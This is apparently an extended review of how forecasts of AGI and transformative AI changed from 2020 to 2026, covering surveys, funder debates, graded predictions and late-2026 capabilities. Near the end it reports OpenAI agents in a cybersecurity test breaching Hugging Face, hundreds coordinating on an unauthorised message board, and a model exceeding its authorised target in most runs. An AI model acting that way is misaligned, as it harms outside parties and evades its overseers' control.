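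Part of the gap comes from different definitions. HLMI requires machines to beat people at every task, including physical ones, while Cotra thought automating AI research would be enough to set off the transformation. The surveys contain two questions close to her milestone, one of which produced answers near her date and the other answers many decades later. In 2023 respondents gave AI a 50% chance of carrying out a machine-learning study and writing a publishable paper by 2042. But they expected full automation of an AI researcher's job to come even later than HLMI, and in 2016 the median estimates for that job had ranged from 80 to 124 years, depending on where respondents had studied.

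In 2023 only 7.6% of respondents said they had already thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, and the whole survey took about 16 minutes. This may help explain why wording affected answers so much, and why respondents might fall back on round numbers. It doesn't show that their dates were too late, because quick answers could just as easily be too early. Several people on the forums nonetheless treated it as a reason to ignore the surveys and trust those who had studied the question longer.

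People who study AGI for years are a selected group, which is a problem for that advice. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* pointed out that anyone who thinks AGI is very far away has less reason to become a leader in AI safety. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by a careers charity, discounts the forecasts of AI company staff for a similar reason. It adds that these staff see the next generation of systems before anyone else and have been among the most accurate about recent progress, even if somewhat too optimistic. Surveying a wider group of researchers reduces the selection but includes many people who know less about the newest models.

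The surveys also have a selection problem, since at least 79% of the people contacted each time did not reply. Grace and colleagues compared samples of respondents and non-respondents in 2023 and found that people working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents. If the missing industry researchers had much shorter timelines, the published date would be too late, but the effect is probably small. If a fifth of respondents worked in industry, as in 2016, then about a third of non-respondents did. Even if industry researchers expected HLMI 20 years sooner than academics, correcting the imbalance would move an average forecast by only two or three years.

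The surveys could entirely miss a change confined to a few laboratories, because those laboratories employ only a small share of the thousands of people who publish at these conferences. In early 2020, half of OpenAI's staff already expected AGI within 15 years, while the wider field was giving dates around 2060. The surveys are compatible with Cotra's claim, which was only about "some parts" of the machine-learning community.

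Selection can explain why the forum had earlier dates than the field all along. The middle forecast at Oxford in 2017 was already 27 years earlier than the one in the previous year's survey. But a difference in attention explains better than selection does why the forum moved between 2020 and 2022 and the field did not. GPT-3 and the scaling laws had been public for two years by the summer of 2022, but their importance for HLMI was obvious only to people who followed the argument closely. Everyone noticed ChatGPT, and the field's forecast then fell by more in 14 months than it had in the previous six years.

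The timing also fits other explanations. ChatGPT and its more capable successor, GPT-4, provided new evidence as well as publicity, so researchers who had reasonably doubted GPT-3 could have changed their minds for good reasons. By October 2023 they had also seen two prominent open letters about the dangers of AI and a great deal of press coverage, so social influence may have changed the field's forecasts in 2023, as it may have changed Metaculus forecasts in April 2022.

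### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

Grace ran the survey again in 2024. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods described the results as "coming soon". Until they are available, the 2047 figure, now three years old, is the latest in the series.

The most recent large survey of experts covers a different group, a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. It includes AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters. Its members put more effort into their answers than the conference authors did. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote over 460,000 words of explanation across the first three surveys.

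In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI also had to cost no more than five times as much as a human worker. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming that this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

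These dates leave out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. A 50% chance overall corresponds to 62.5% on the conditional forecast (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which is halfway between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065, or about 2057. The target is easier than HLMI because it excludes physical work, but the date is ten years later than the one the conference authors gave in 2023. The people, the question and the method are all different, so this doesn't mean that expert timelines have lengthened since then. It does suggest that spending longer on a survey doesn't automatically produce an early date.

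In 2025 the institute asked what percentage of panellists would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" progress as the best description of AI in 2030, then reported the answers as probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) objected that a forecast share of panellists is not a probability. Someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" may think there is almost no chance that progress will be rapid. The 2026 question about AGI avoids this mistake by asking for the probability that a majority will agree that AGI has arrived, but the answer still depends partly on how readily experts will accept that it has.

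The panel's most useful feature for tracking change is repeated surveys of the same people. In 2026, a group of 264 experts and superforecasters repeated their forecast from the previous summer of how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Both averages had moved only slightly in nine months, and both groups now expected an effect about as large as electricity's.

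People with views typical of the AI safety community still expect AI much sooner. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that half of the respondents to AI Digest's survey expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. The conference authors surveyed in 2023 put the chance of HLMI by 2040 below 50%. Both surveys used the term HLMI, so different definitions cannot account for much of the gap.

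## What did shorter timelines change in funding, strategy and careers?

The clearest changes people reported were to their own savings, work and family plans. Grants that a funder made or refused because its timelines had shortened are much harder to find. Some funders had supported AI safety for years while expecting transformative AI to take decades, because they thought even a small chance of it arriving early was worth preparing for. A shorter median estimate therefore gave them less to change than the amount of debate might suggest.

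### Changes in plans and changes in mood

In her August 2022 update, Cotra wrote that the biggest change she expected in her own behaviour was expressing urgency more forcefully, and less sheepishly, when recruiting people to work on AI safety or policy. Her career already suited short timelines. Her new forecast also meant, in theory, that Open Philanthropy should move money to AI from other risks, such as pandemics, but this made no practical difference. Even under the old forecast, the organisation had wanted to spend more on AI than it did, and it mainly lacked the capacity to find and assess grants.

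Cotra was also considering a change of strategy. She wanted to think in more detail about the possibility that AI systems too limited to be dangerous might do a lot of alignment research in the last few months or year before dangerous ones appeared.

About ten people described personal effects in answer to *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum. Some had changed their plans substantially:

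| Area | Reported changes |
|---|---|
| Saving | One person left workplace pension schemes. Another had aimed to save 70% of their income and was now happy with 30 to 50%. |
| Family | One couple postponed a second child indefinitely after the respondent's timeline collapsed in 2020. |
| Work | One person moved into AI. Another dropped research on priorities and group rationality because it seemed too slow. |
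| Donations | One person gave to AI work for the first time, choosing MIRI and Epoch. Another now gave only to reducing existential risks. |

Others mainly described distress. One person, whose timeline had shortened by about 20 years within a few months, compared it to a terminal diagnosis and sought counselling. Another spent weeks in a daze after reading Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity" post. Distress did not reliably predict who changed their plans. A respondent with severe insomnia did not intend to change careers because they saw little useful to do, while the person who dropped the slow research reported hardly any emotional effect. The respondents chose to answer, so their stories don't show how common any of this was.

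The same belief can also lead to opposite plans. The person who saved less reasoned that savings would hardly matter if transformative AI came within ten years. Someone answering a similar LessWrong question, *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life*, expected AGI either to fix everything or to kill everyone. This person therefore planned only for a world without AGI, and hoped to make enough money to retire early.

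### A prize for changing a funder's mind

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a grant-maker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered to pay people who could change its forecasts. Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022), in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, wrote that better answers would affect how the fund allocated hundreds of millions of dollars. They published its current probabilities and the changes that would earn a prize:

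| Claim | Current probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by January 2100 | 60% | 30% | not offered |
| If AGI comes by 2070, losing control of it causes extinction or drastically limits humanity's future | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |

AGI here meant AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or that changed the world just as profoundly. The fund also offered smaller prizes, from $15,000 to $200,000, for useful work that didn't move a probability this far. It arranged for a panel of superforecasters to review some entries in case its own staff were unwilling to admit a mistake.

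The probabilities were Nick Beckstead's own and did not necessarily represent the views of his colleagues at the fund. He said his forecast gave each year at the start of the century about twice the probability of each year at the end. If 60% is spread that way between late 2022 and 2100, the chance of AGI starts at about 1% a year. The total reaches 20% by 2043, matching the figure he gave, and 50% only in the early 2080s. Beckstead knew that Cotra had shortened her timeline, and he thought AGI was possible within five to ten years, but he had not found any argument for such an early date strong enough to change his forecast much. A funder could evidently make AI a top priority with a median some 40 years later than Cotra's.

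The fund set the thresholds high because it thought large changes would have much clearer consequences for its work. Going from 20% to 45%, for example, multiplies the odds by 3.3, slightly more than the factor of three by which Cotra had raised her odds of transformative AI by 2036.

Nobody found out whether an essay could change the fund's views that much, because FTX filed for bankruptcy in November and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead wrote that the prizes would very probably go unpaid. In *Will AI Worldview Prize Funding Be Replaced?*, Arel (2022) described spending a couple of weeks on research for an entry and planning to spend five more. About a week later, Schukraft (2022) promised a replacement in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, which would accept work published since the day the original prize opened. Open Philanthropy (2023) offered $225,000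 in total, less than half of one of the fund's $500,000 prizes.

### Did Open Philanthropy plan for too late a date?

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (December 2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy and the effective altruists around it, particularly in Oxford, of having held badly mistaken views before ChatGPT. He described these views as a median of 30 years or more until AGI and a chance of 10% or less that AGI would ruin humanity. He believed that these views had determined how funding was allocated and that their holders had promoted them at the expense of saner ones. He asked for evidence that people who expected AGI sooner or thought it more dangerous had ever controlled substantial funding or had the organisation's reputation behind them. He would not count tolerance of internal debate or forum posts by mid-level employees.

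Yudkowsky cited Cotra's 2020 median and a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that put the risk at about 5%. He also recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that these reports represented the outlook that would decide MIRI's chances of funding. The reports are public, but his recollection is the only source for the conversation. Both he, as MIRI's co-founder, and the former Open Philanthropy staff who answered him had a stake in the dispute.

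His description of the organisation's beliefs was fairly accurate. In the LessWrong discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a researcher whose former institute had received Open Philanthropy grants agreed that roughly 30 years and 10% was a reasonable summary for 2020. Karnofsky, who oversaw the organisation's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, pointed to his estimates from November 2021, when he gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2060, a decade later than Cotra's median. By the time of the dispute, he gave it more than a 50% chance by about 2031.

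The charge against Oxford was weaker. Toby Ord answered it by citing a 2017 exercise at the Future of Humanity Institute in which the middle forecast was 2034. William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, said his own timelines had been wrong but that he did not speak for Oxford. He also recalled that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report forecast.

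It is harder to tell whether long median timelines determined the grants. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, disputed the charge that they did. He said many staff thought they could do more good in worlds where AI came early, and so aimed grants at those worlds. He quoted a 2016 essay in which Karnofsky called the 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years an important reason for giving the cause such high priority. The essay is the best evidence against the charge, because Karnofsky published it six years before ChatGPT and it connects an early date directly to spending.

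Karnofsky added that he had spent significant time considering what Open Philanthropy should do if it had only ten, five or three years. He also thought that following the people with the shortest timelines would often have led to worse decisions, because many of them wanted more money for alignment research and less work on policy. The researcher from the funded institute remembered an Open Philanthropy employee refusing to share an opinion for fear that grantees would adopt it. These accounts are first-hand, but nobody produced documents to support them.

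Yudkowsky had said in advance that conceding a 10% chance by 2036 would not excuse anyone. He compared it to a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship telling the passengers that there is a 10% chance of it going down within the week. In reply to Shlegeris, he added that whether preparing for an early date excused the expert depended on what would have happened without him. He also said that researchers funded by people who expected AGI to be far off tended to write papers that did more harm than good, but he gave no examples. Shlegeris responded that the comparison failed because Open Philanthropy was among the main groups acting on the possibility that the ship would sink early.

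Yudkowsky's complaint about publicity has more support. The timelines reports that Open Philanthropy published before ChatGPT gave either Cotra's median or later dates. Davidson's model, which gave an earlier date, came out two months after ChatGPT. An engineer who worked on it said the basic argument existed in a spreadsheet by December 2021 and the report was nearly final before ChatGPT. If so, the public still heard the longer timelines first, but not because Open Philanthropy was hiding a short one until it became respectable. Cotra's 2022 update, with a median 18 years away, appeared before ChatGPT, but as a personal post of the kind Yudkowsky had ruled out.

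He also claimed that all the money in Open Philanthropy's contest had gone to critiques arguing for later dates and lower risk. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, lists six winning entries out of 135. One argued that financial markets did not expect AGI within 30 years, and another that deceptive AI was less than 1% likely by default. None of the six titles suggests an earlier date or a greater danger. Schukraft cautioned that the judges did not endorse every conclusion and that another panel could reasonably have chosen differently. The contest took place after ChatGPT's release, so it can't show what guided grants before then.

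Yudkowsky suspected that forecasters, too, had told Open Philanthropy what it wanted to hear. Evidence from the superforecasters in the 2022 persuasion tournament makes this unlikely. Open Philanthropy did not fund the tournament, according to Schukraft, although it later gave the organisers $75,000 for the results and recommended $6.3 million for their future research. The superforecasters also expected far smaller training runs than Cotra did, and copying her would have led them to expect larger ones. Yudkowsky accepted that he should consider it somewhat more likely that their forecasts were honest but bad.

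Neither side identified a grant that Open Philanthropy made or refused because of its timelines. One commenter said that the organisation had considered giving MIRI between $500,000 and $1.5 million and had chosen the lowest figure because of the signal it would send. If so, the decision was about reputation rather than timelines. The public list of grants is also incomplete. Another participant had failed to find Steinhardt's 2021 forecasting contest in Open Philanthropy's records. Steinhardt said in the thread that the organisation had paid for it, and guessed that the money had gone directly to Hypermind.

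### When does a timeline change a decision?

In 2022 Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, argued in *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* that people had already got most of the benefit from studying timelines. In his view, surveys and reports had made AGI this century a respectable possibility, and slightly better ones were unlikely to persuade anyone still unconvinced. Yet people had spent at least dozens of working years on the question, and perhaps thousands.

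Brundage's main argument was that most useful actions are the same whether AGI is fairly near or fairly far. In either case, he thought, companies should assess the risks of their systems, competent people should join governments, and work on regulation should begin. He thought the date would matter if the question were whether AGI was one year or 100 years away, but much less within the range people seriously debated.

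He had also found good forecasts less useful than expected. He and his colleagues had been confident, correctly, that language and image models would improve greatly between 2020 and 2022, but this did not help them prepare very much. They still had to study each system as it appeared, and they could not have anticipated some of the risks. This is good evidence about how useful two-year forecasts are, but weaker evidence about whether to start a ten-year project.

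Brundage himself granted that timelines could affect careers, the choice of research and policies that take decades. Suppose, for example, that a master's degree takes two years and makes every later year of work 40% more useful. With a seven-year timeline, the choice makes no difference, since five years at 1.4 equal seven ordinary years. The degree is better only if the timeline is longer than that. Someone whose timeline shortens from 30 years to five should therefore skip the degree and start work now, while someone whose timeline shortens from 30 years to 20 should still take it.

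The calculation changes if some years matter more than others. *Timelines to what* gives work three times as much weight if AI arrives before 2029 as if it arrives between 2029 and 2036, and a third as much if it arrives later. The numbers are a rough adaptation of answers from a 2024 internal survey at Coefficient Giving, and the author warns that they could be totally wrong. For an imaginary forecaster, they work out like this:

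| Arrival | Probability | Weight | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 10% | 3 | 39% |
| 2029 to 2036 | 25% | 1 | 33% |
| After 2036 | 65% | 1/3 | 28% |

This person thinks AI will probably arrive after 2036 but should give 72% of the weight to earlier dates. A funder can reason the same way, so Open Philanthropy could plan for a short timeline even with a long median. The table would change a lot if the 10% were halved, but not if the median moved from 2060 to 2050.

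Early arrival dates for AI do not deserve extra weight for every purpose. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* points out that a later arrival leaves more time to build resources and understand the problem. It concludes that efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably achieve most if AI is two to ten years away, and that direct work suits the shorter end of that range. *Enough about AI timelines* warns that people who hurry often replace a good plan with a worse one because they assume work unfinished by the median date won't count.

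Brundage said he would reconsider if he saw several past cases of timeline research leading people to change their plans sensibly, in ways that the older evidence could not have justified. The forum respondents did change their plans, but few said which research had persuaded them. It is also too early to know whether the person who dropped the slow projects, or the couple who put off having a child, chose well.

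## How have the forecasts of 2020 to 2022 turned out?

AI has passed most of the tests that people chose in 2021 and 2022 as signs of fast progress, so those who expected rapid progress on benchmarks have done well so far. Nearly all the forecasts of AGI and transformative AI from those years are still open, because most of their dates fall in the 2030s or later. It is also too early to judge the forecasts of AGI by about 2030.

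Two forecasts were detailed enough to check point by point. Kokotajlo wrote a story about the years up to 2026, and more of it came true than not. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (April 2022), Matthew Barnett and a fellow forecaster, Tamay Besiroglu, bet against fast progress, and both had conceded by the end of 2023.

| Forecast | Wording | Date | Probability | Standing in December 2026 |
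|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, November 2021 | AI able to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | End of 2025 | At least 16% | Resolved: it happened |
| Barnett and Besiroglu, April 2022 | "no more than one of the following events will occur" | 1 January 2026 | Even odds | Resolved: wrong |
| Branwen, May 2022 | Large companies "too terrified of PR to deploy models" openly | May 2024 | None given | Resolved: wrong |
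| Kokotajlo, August 2021 | A story, including "The age of the AI assistant has finally dawned" | 2022 to 2026 | None given | Partly resolved: more right than wrong |
| Fire-alarm post, April 2022 | "extremely dangerous levels of capability" | April 2025 to April 2029 | Over 30% | Partly resolved: depends on the meaning of "extremely" |
| Cotra, August 2022 | Transformative AI | About 2026 | 10% | Partly resolved: not so far |
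| Weak AGI question, April 2022 | "first weakly general AI system" | January 2032 | 50% | Open |
| Porby, September 2022 | AGI | About 2030 | 50% | Open |
| Cannell, October 2022 | AGI | 2032 | 75% | Open |
| Cotra, August 2022 | Transformative AI | 2036 and 2040 | 35% and 50% | Open |
| Conference authors, summer 2022 | HLMI | About 2060 | 50% | Open |

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo published this year-by-year story in August 2021, fifteen months before ChatGPT. He gave no probabilities. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he made his best guess about each year, then treated that guess as fact when predicting the next.

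*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 predictions from the first three years:

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The share of predictions that came true fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, which is normal for a story in which each year builds on the last. The grader spent about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, so another person could reach different totals. One of the predictions the grader admired most was that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models, but Collier counts it as a miss.

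Some of the story's claims are specific enough to compare with events directly:

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2023: revenue repays training costs of over $100 million within about a year | Right. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $2 billion by the end of 2023. |
| 2024: the largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Close. One estimate for Grok 2, a 2024 model, is 3 × 10²⁵. |
| Mid-2024: the United States restricts chip exports to China | Right, but it happened in late 2022. |
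| 2024: new factories end the chip shortage | Wrong. The shortage got worse and most of the factories ran late. |
| 2024: excitement about chatbots fades | Wrong. |
| 2025: longer reasoning matters more than bigger models | Largely right. |
| 2025: AI learns to play the negotiation game *Diplomacy* well | Meta's program Cicero did so in 2022. |
| By 2026: AI propaganda divides the internet into separate ideological camps | Wrong, as far as anyone can measure. |
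| 2026: AI assistants arrive, and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots | Right about assistants, too low on users. |

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists the export controls, *Diplomacy* and propaganda as the main exceptions to an otherwise very accurate story. Kokotajlo also expected assistants to play video games with their users. He told Collier that he had not worked out the cost. A model has to process a huge number of images to follow a game in real time, and the feature would bring in little money.

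He got the sequence of technical steps right by asking what each new system would make possible. A program that predicts text can become a chatbot, a chatbot can write notes to itself while it works, and several chatbots can check one another's work. He thought he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years. The grader found his technical claims more accurate than his claims about society, which fits the failure of the propaganda forecast.

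People remember this scenario, out of all those that forecasters wrote in 2021, partly because it did well, so its success should be discounted somewhat. The scenario also ends before AGI arrives. It is good evidence that Kokotajlo could foresee five years of progress in language models, but weaker evidence about later steps, such as AI taking over AI research, which nobody had observed.

### The bet against short timelines

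Barnett and Besiroglu made their offer in reply to the fire-alarm post. They listed seven events and offered to bet that no more than one would happen by 1 January 2026, at even odds, or by 1 January 2030, at 3:1 odds in their favour.

Two people accepted. Tomás B. staked $500 against their $500 on the 2026 version. Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against their $500 on the 2030 version, which made sense only if he saw at least a 75% chance that two or more of the events would happen (1,500 ÷ 2,000). Barnett took the other side of that bet even though he expected to lose it, because he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even on average.

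| Event | Barnett's later view | Standing at 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% on every task in MMLU | The trend pointed above 90% within a few years | Unclear. GPT-4 averaged 86% in 2023, but the condition covers each subject separately. |
| A training run of over 10³⁰ FLOP, or on hardware worth $1 billion at cloud prices | Would happen if spending stayed on trend | Probably met, through the $1 billion clause |
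| Over 90% on MATH without a calculator | Needed only basic competence | Almost certainly met, since models were solving much harder Olympiad problems |
| Over 80% on the hardest programming problems in APPS, a coding benchmark | Faulty programs could pass the benchmark's checks | Unclear. Models had become far better at programming, but the condition needs a score on this benchmark. |
| Olympiad gold medal | Easier than the experts had suggested | Met in July 2025 |
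| A robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away | Still thought he was right | Probably not met. It needs a published error rate below 1%. |
| Tesla's self-driving system makes under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Had not realised how far people drive without one | Probably not met. Tesla would have to count mistakes that a human driver prevented. |

Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December, long before either deadline or the Olympiad gold medal, so their concessions were also good forecasts. The gold medal and one other event were enough for their opponents to win the 2026 bet.

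Minerva's score on MATH first made Barnett doubt that he would win. He had relied on other people's descriptions of the benchmark as very hard. When he downloaded it, he found that many of the problems needed only routine calculation, and he later estimated the share at about 80%. He concluded that the test was easy, not that language models had become surprisingly good at mathematics. His opponent replied that this was still a reason for Barnett to shorten his timeline, since it meant existing models had been more capable than anyone had noticed.

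Readers also disputed whether the bet tested short timelines at all. Someone who gives dangerous AI a 30% chance doesn't have to give these milestones a 75% chance, so they could consistently believe the fire-alarm post and refuse the bet. Money is also worth little to a person who expects a catastrophe before the payout. One reader calculated that a winner of the 2030 bet would earn 33% in eight years, less than an ordinary stock fund would return. The small number of takers is therefore poor evidence that people on LessWrong did not believe what they said, although another reader suspected they did not.

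After the concession, a commenter argued that Barnett should now accept the fire-alarm post's timeline of three to seven years. He refused, because he had always expected AI to do well on tests long before it changed the world. His median for AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025 in two years, and his median for AI that radically transforms human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047. He had been wrong about how hard the tests were, but the bet did not test his expectation of a long delay before AI changed the world.

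### What Branwen expected in May 2022

In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern Branwen predicted what would happen in AI over the following two years. He has since added corrections in brackets. By his own account, his most important mistake was thinking that the largest companies would fear bad publicity too much to let people use their best models directly. He expected them to use the models behind the scenes, for example to rank search results, while start-ups built the striking products.

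OpenAI released ChatGPT six months later. Branwen now describes the launch as a "Sputnik moment" that panicked the large companies into removing their guardrails. He doesn't feel bad about the error, because nobody inside or outside OpenAI foresaw how popular a somewhat better model with a convenient web page would be.

That is a fair excuse for missing when the rush began, but a less convincing one for missing the rush itself, since Kokotajlo's story had already described growing excitement about chatbots and enough revenue to pay for training by 2023. The mistake matters for timelines because revenue pays for larger training runs. Three months before ChatGPT, Cotra had counted the lack of valuable products as a reason to expect transformative AI later.

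Branwen's other predictions had mixed results. He expected someone to build good music generators, and the companies Suno and Udio did. He expected large vision models to stop being fooled by altered images, but researchers abandoned that line of work before anyone had shown that this had happened. He also hoped for a much larger successor to Gato. Instead, Google's chief executive merged Google Brain with DeepMind after ChatGPT's release and had the combined laboratory build Gemini, so the Gato research stopped.

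He listed mathematics only as a possible surprise, suggesting that automated theorem proving might soon improve suddenly. Little of that improvement had happened by May 2024, but by the end of 2026 mathematics was one of the clearest cases of AI exceeding expectations.

### The weak AGI question, test by test

The Metaculus question on weak AGI has still not resolved, almost seven years after it opened. In December 2022, the median forecast was October 2027. In June 2026 it was June 2028, and later that year it was 3 September 2027, with half of the probability between September 2026 and November 2029. The net change over four years of rapid progress was only about a month.

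Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four tests as passed by February 2026:

| Test | Model Mollick credits | How it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation at the level of the Loebner Prize's silver award | GPT-4.5 | Plausibly passed, on an equivalent test |
| 90% on hard Winograd schemas | GPT-3 | Doubtful for GPT-3, which scored 78% on Winogrande, a hard set of this kind. Later models are much stronger. |
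| 75th percentile on SAT mathematics | GPT-4 | Plausibly passed, but the rules allow fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play | None | Not yet passed in February |

Even if every claim in the table is right, the question stays open, because it requires a single system to pass all four tests and Mollick credits three different models with passing them. The limit on SAT exams is also a problem for any model trained on a large part of the web.

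The Atari game may be more of an administrative obstacle than a technical one. General models have been slow at video games. According to *hurtling through 2026* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* for the first time in May, taking about 112,000 steps. But newer models learn unfamiliar games well, and a company gains little from training one on a 1984 Atari game and documenting the result. The Metaculus date now depends partly on when somebody runs the tests, so it is a poor guide to how close AGI is.

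### What AI can do in late 2026

OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the new model scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 100% on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which places a model in unfamiliar game-like environments without telling it the rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* confirms the ARC-AGI-3 score for a setup that preserves the model's reasoning from one step to the next. The model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

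AI has also settled famous open problems in mathematics. According to OpenAI, Astra had helped solve long-standing problems before its release. In November, OpenAI's AI disproved a well-known conjecture about the shortest paths along the edges of many-sided shapes, as Gil Kalai (November 2026) described in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*. On 2 December, Anthropic published a counterexample by its model Claude that answers the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces that had been open for decades.

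The most useful measure for software comes from METR, which tests AI systems. METR times human experts on a range of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In January 2026 the best published figure was about five hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the figure would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be under about 40.

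Only seven weeks later, Cotra (2026) judged that forecast much too cautious in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, reported that the figure had historically doubled about every 210 days, and every 135 days in 2025. Starting from 12 hours in early March, it would reach about 32 hours by the end of December at the slower rate and 56 at the faster one. The starting point is very uncertain because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge such a model, and the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

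The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, accepts that Astra is impressive, but in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) he denies that its ARC-AGI score proves it is an AGI, and he expects many failures on open-ended work in the real world. Models are easier to train on mathematics, programming and games because a computer can check the answers. None of the results above shows how well a model would run a hospital or choose a research programme.

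### The fire alarm and Cotra's 10%

The fire-alarm post's window of three to seven years runs from April 2025 to April 2029, so 20 of its 48 months have passed. The post did not define "extremely dangerous". When discussing the bet, the post's author described the danger as AI that is extremely good at software engineering but has only a modest understanding of the physical world, and said it could be a threat before it could drive a car.

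Recent systems fit the first half of that description. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) found that about 700 agents had joined the attack after communicating on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI has since built a test based on the incident. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra did so in none.

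Someone who meant "able to do serious damage through computers" can reasonably say that the post was right, but someone who meant "able to take control from humanity" cannot say so yet. Either way, the author gave only a chance of over 30%, and one outcome can't show whether that number was correct. If a sceptic had said 5%, the event happening would favour the author by six to one (0.30 ÷ 0.05), while its not happening would favour the sceptic by only about 1.4 to one (0.95 ÷ 0.70).

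Cotra's 10% chance of transformative AI by about 2026 is even harder to judge from its outcome. By December 2026, AI had not transformed the world or taken over most AI research. But that outcome was only 1.1 times as probable under a sceptic's 1% forecast as under Cotra's (0.99 ÷ 0.90), so it is very weak evidence against hers. Historians could also later date the transformation to 2026, if they decide that the developments that made it inevitable had happened by then.

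It is more informative to check how she spread the probability over the years, which readers had questioned in 2022. She gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2026 and a 15% chance by 2030. Once 2026 passes without it, that leaves a chance of (15 − 10) ÷ 90, or under 6%, that it arrives by 2030. Few people who follow AI closely would now give so low a figure.

### Forecasts made in 2025 and 2026

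Forecasts have moved in both directions since then. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI automates programming and then improves itself to superintelligence during 2027. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for when AI would automate programming was late 2029. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later revised to 75%.

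| Forecast | Late 2025 | April to June 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weak AGI | October 2027 | June 2028 | September 2027 |
| Metaculus, harder question on general AI | June 2033 | February 2033 | November 2030 |
| Kokotajlo, automated programming | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | See below |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) announced the move to mid-2028 on 2 April. In August the group published a simple calculation behind such dates, based on how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers were then working at 2x the speed they would without AI, a gain of 1. He also estimated that the gain doubles every five months and that full automation corresponds to a speed of 20x, a gain of 19. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

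The result depends heavily on the starting speed, which nobody knows well:

| Speed in August 2026 | Basis | Months to 20x | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | Kokotajlo's lower bound, from a METR study | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| 2x | Kokotajlo's estimate | 21 | May 2028 |
| 4x | Survey of Anthropic's staff | 13 | Autumn 2027 |

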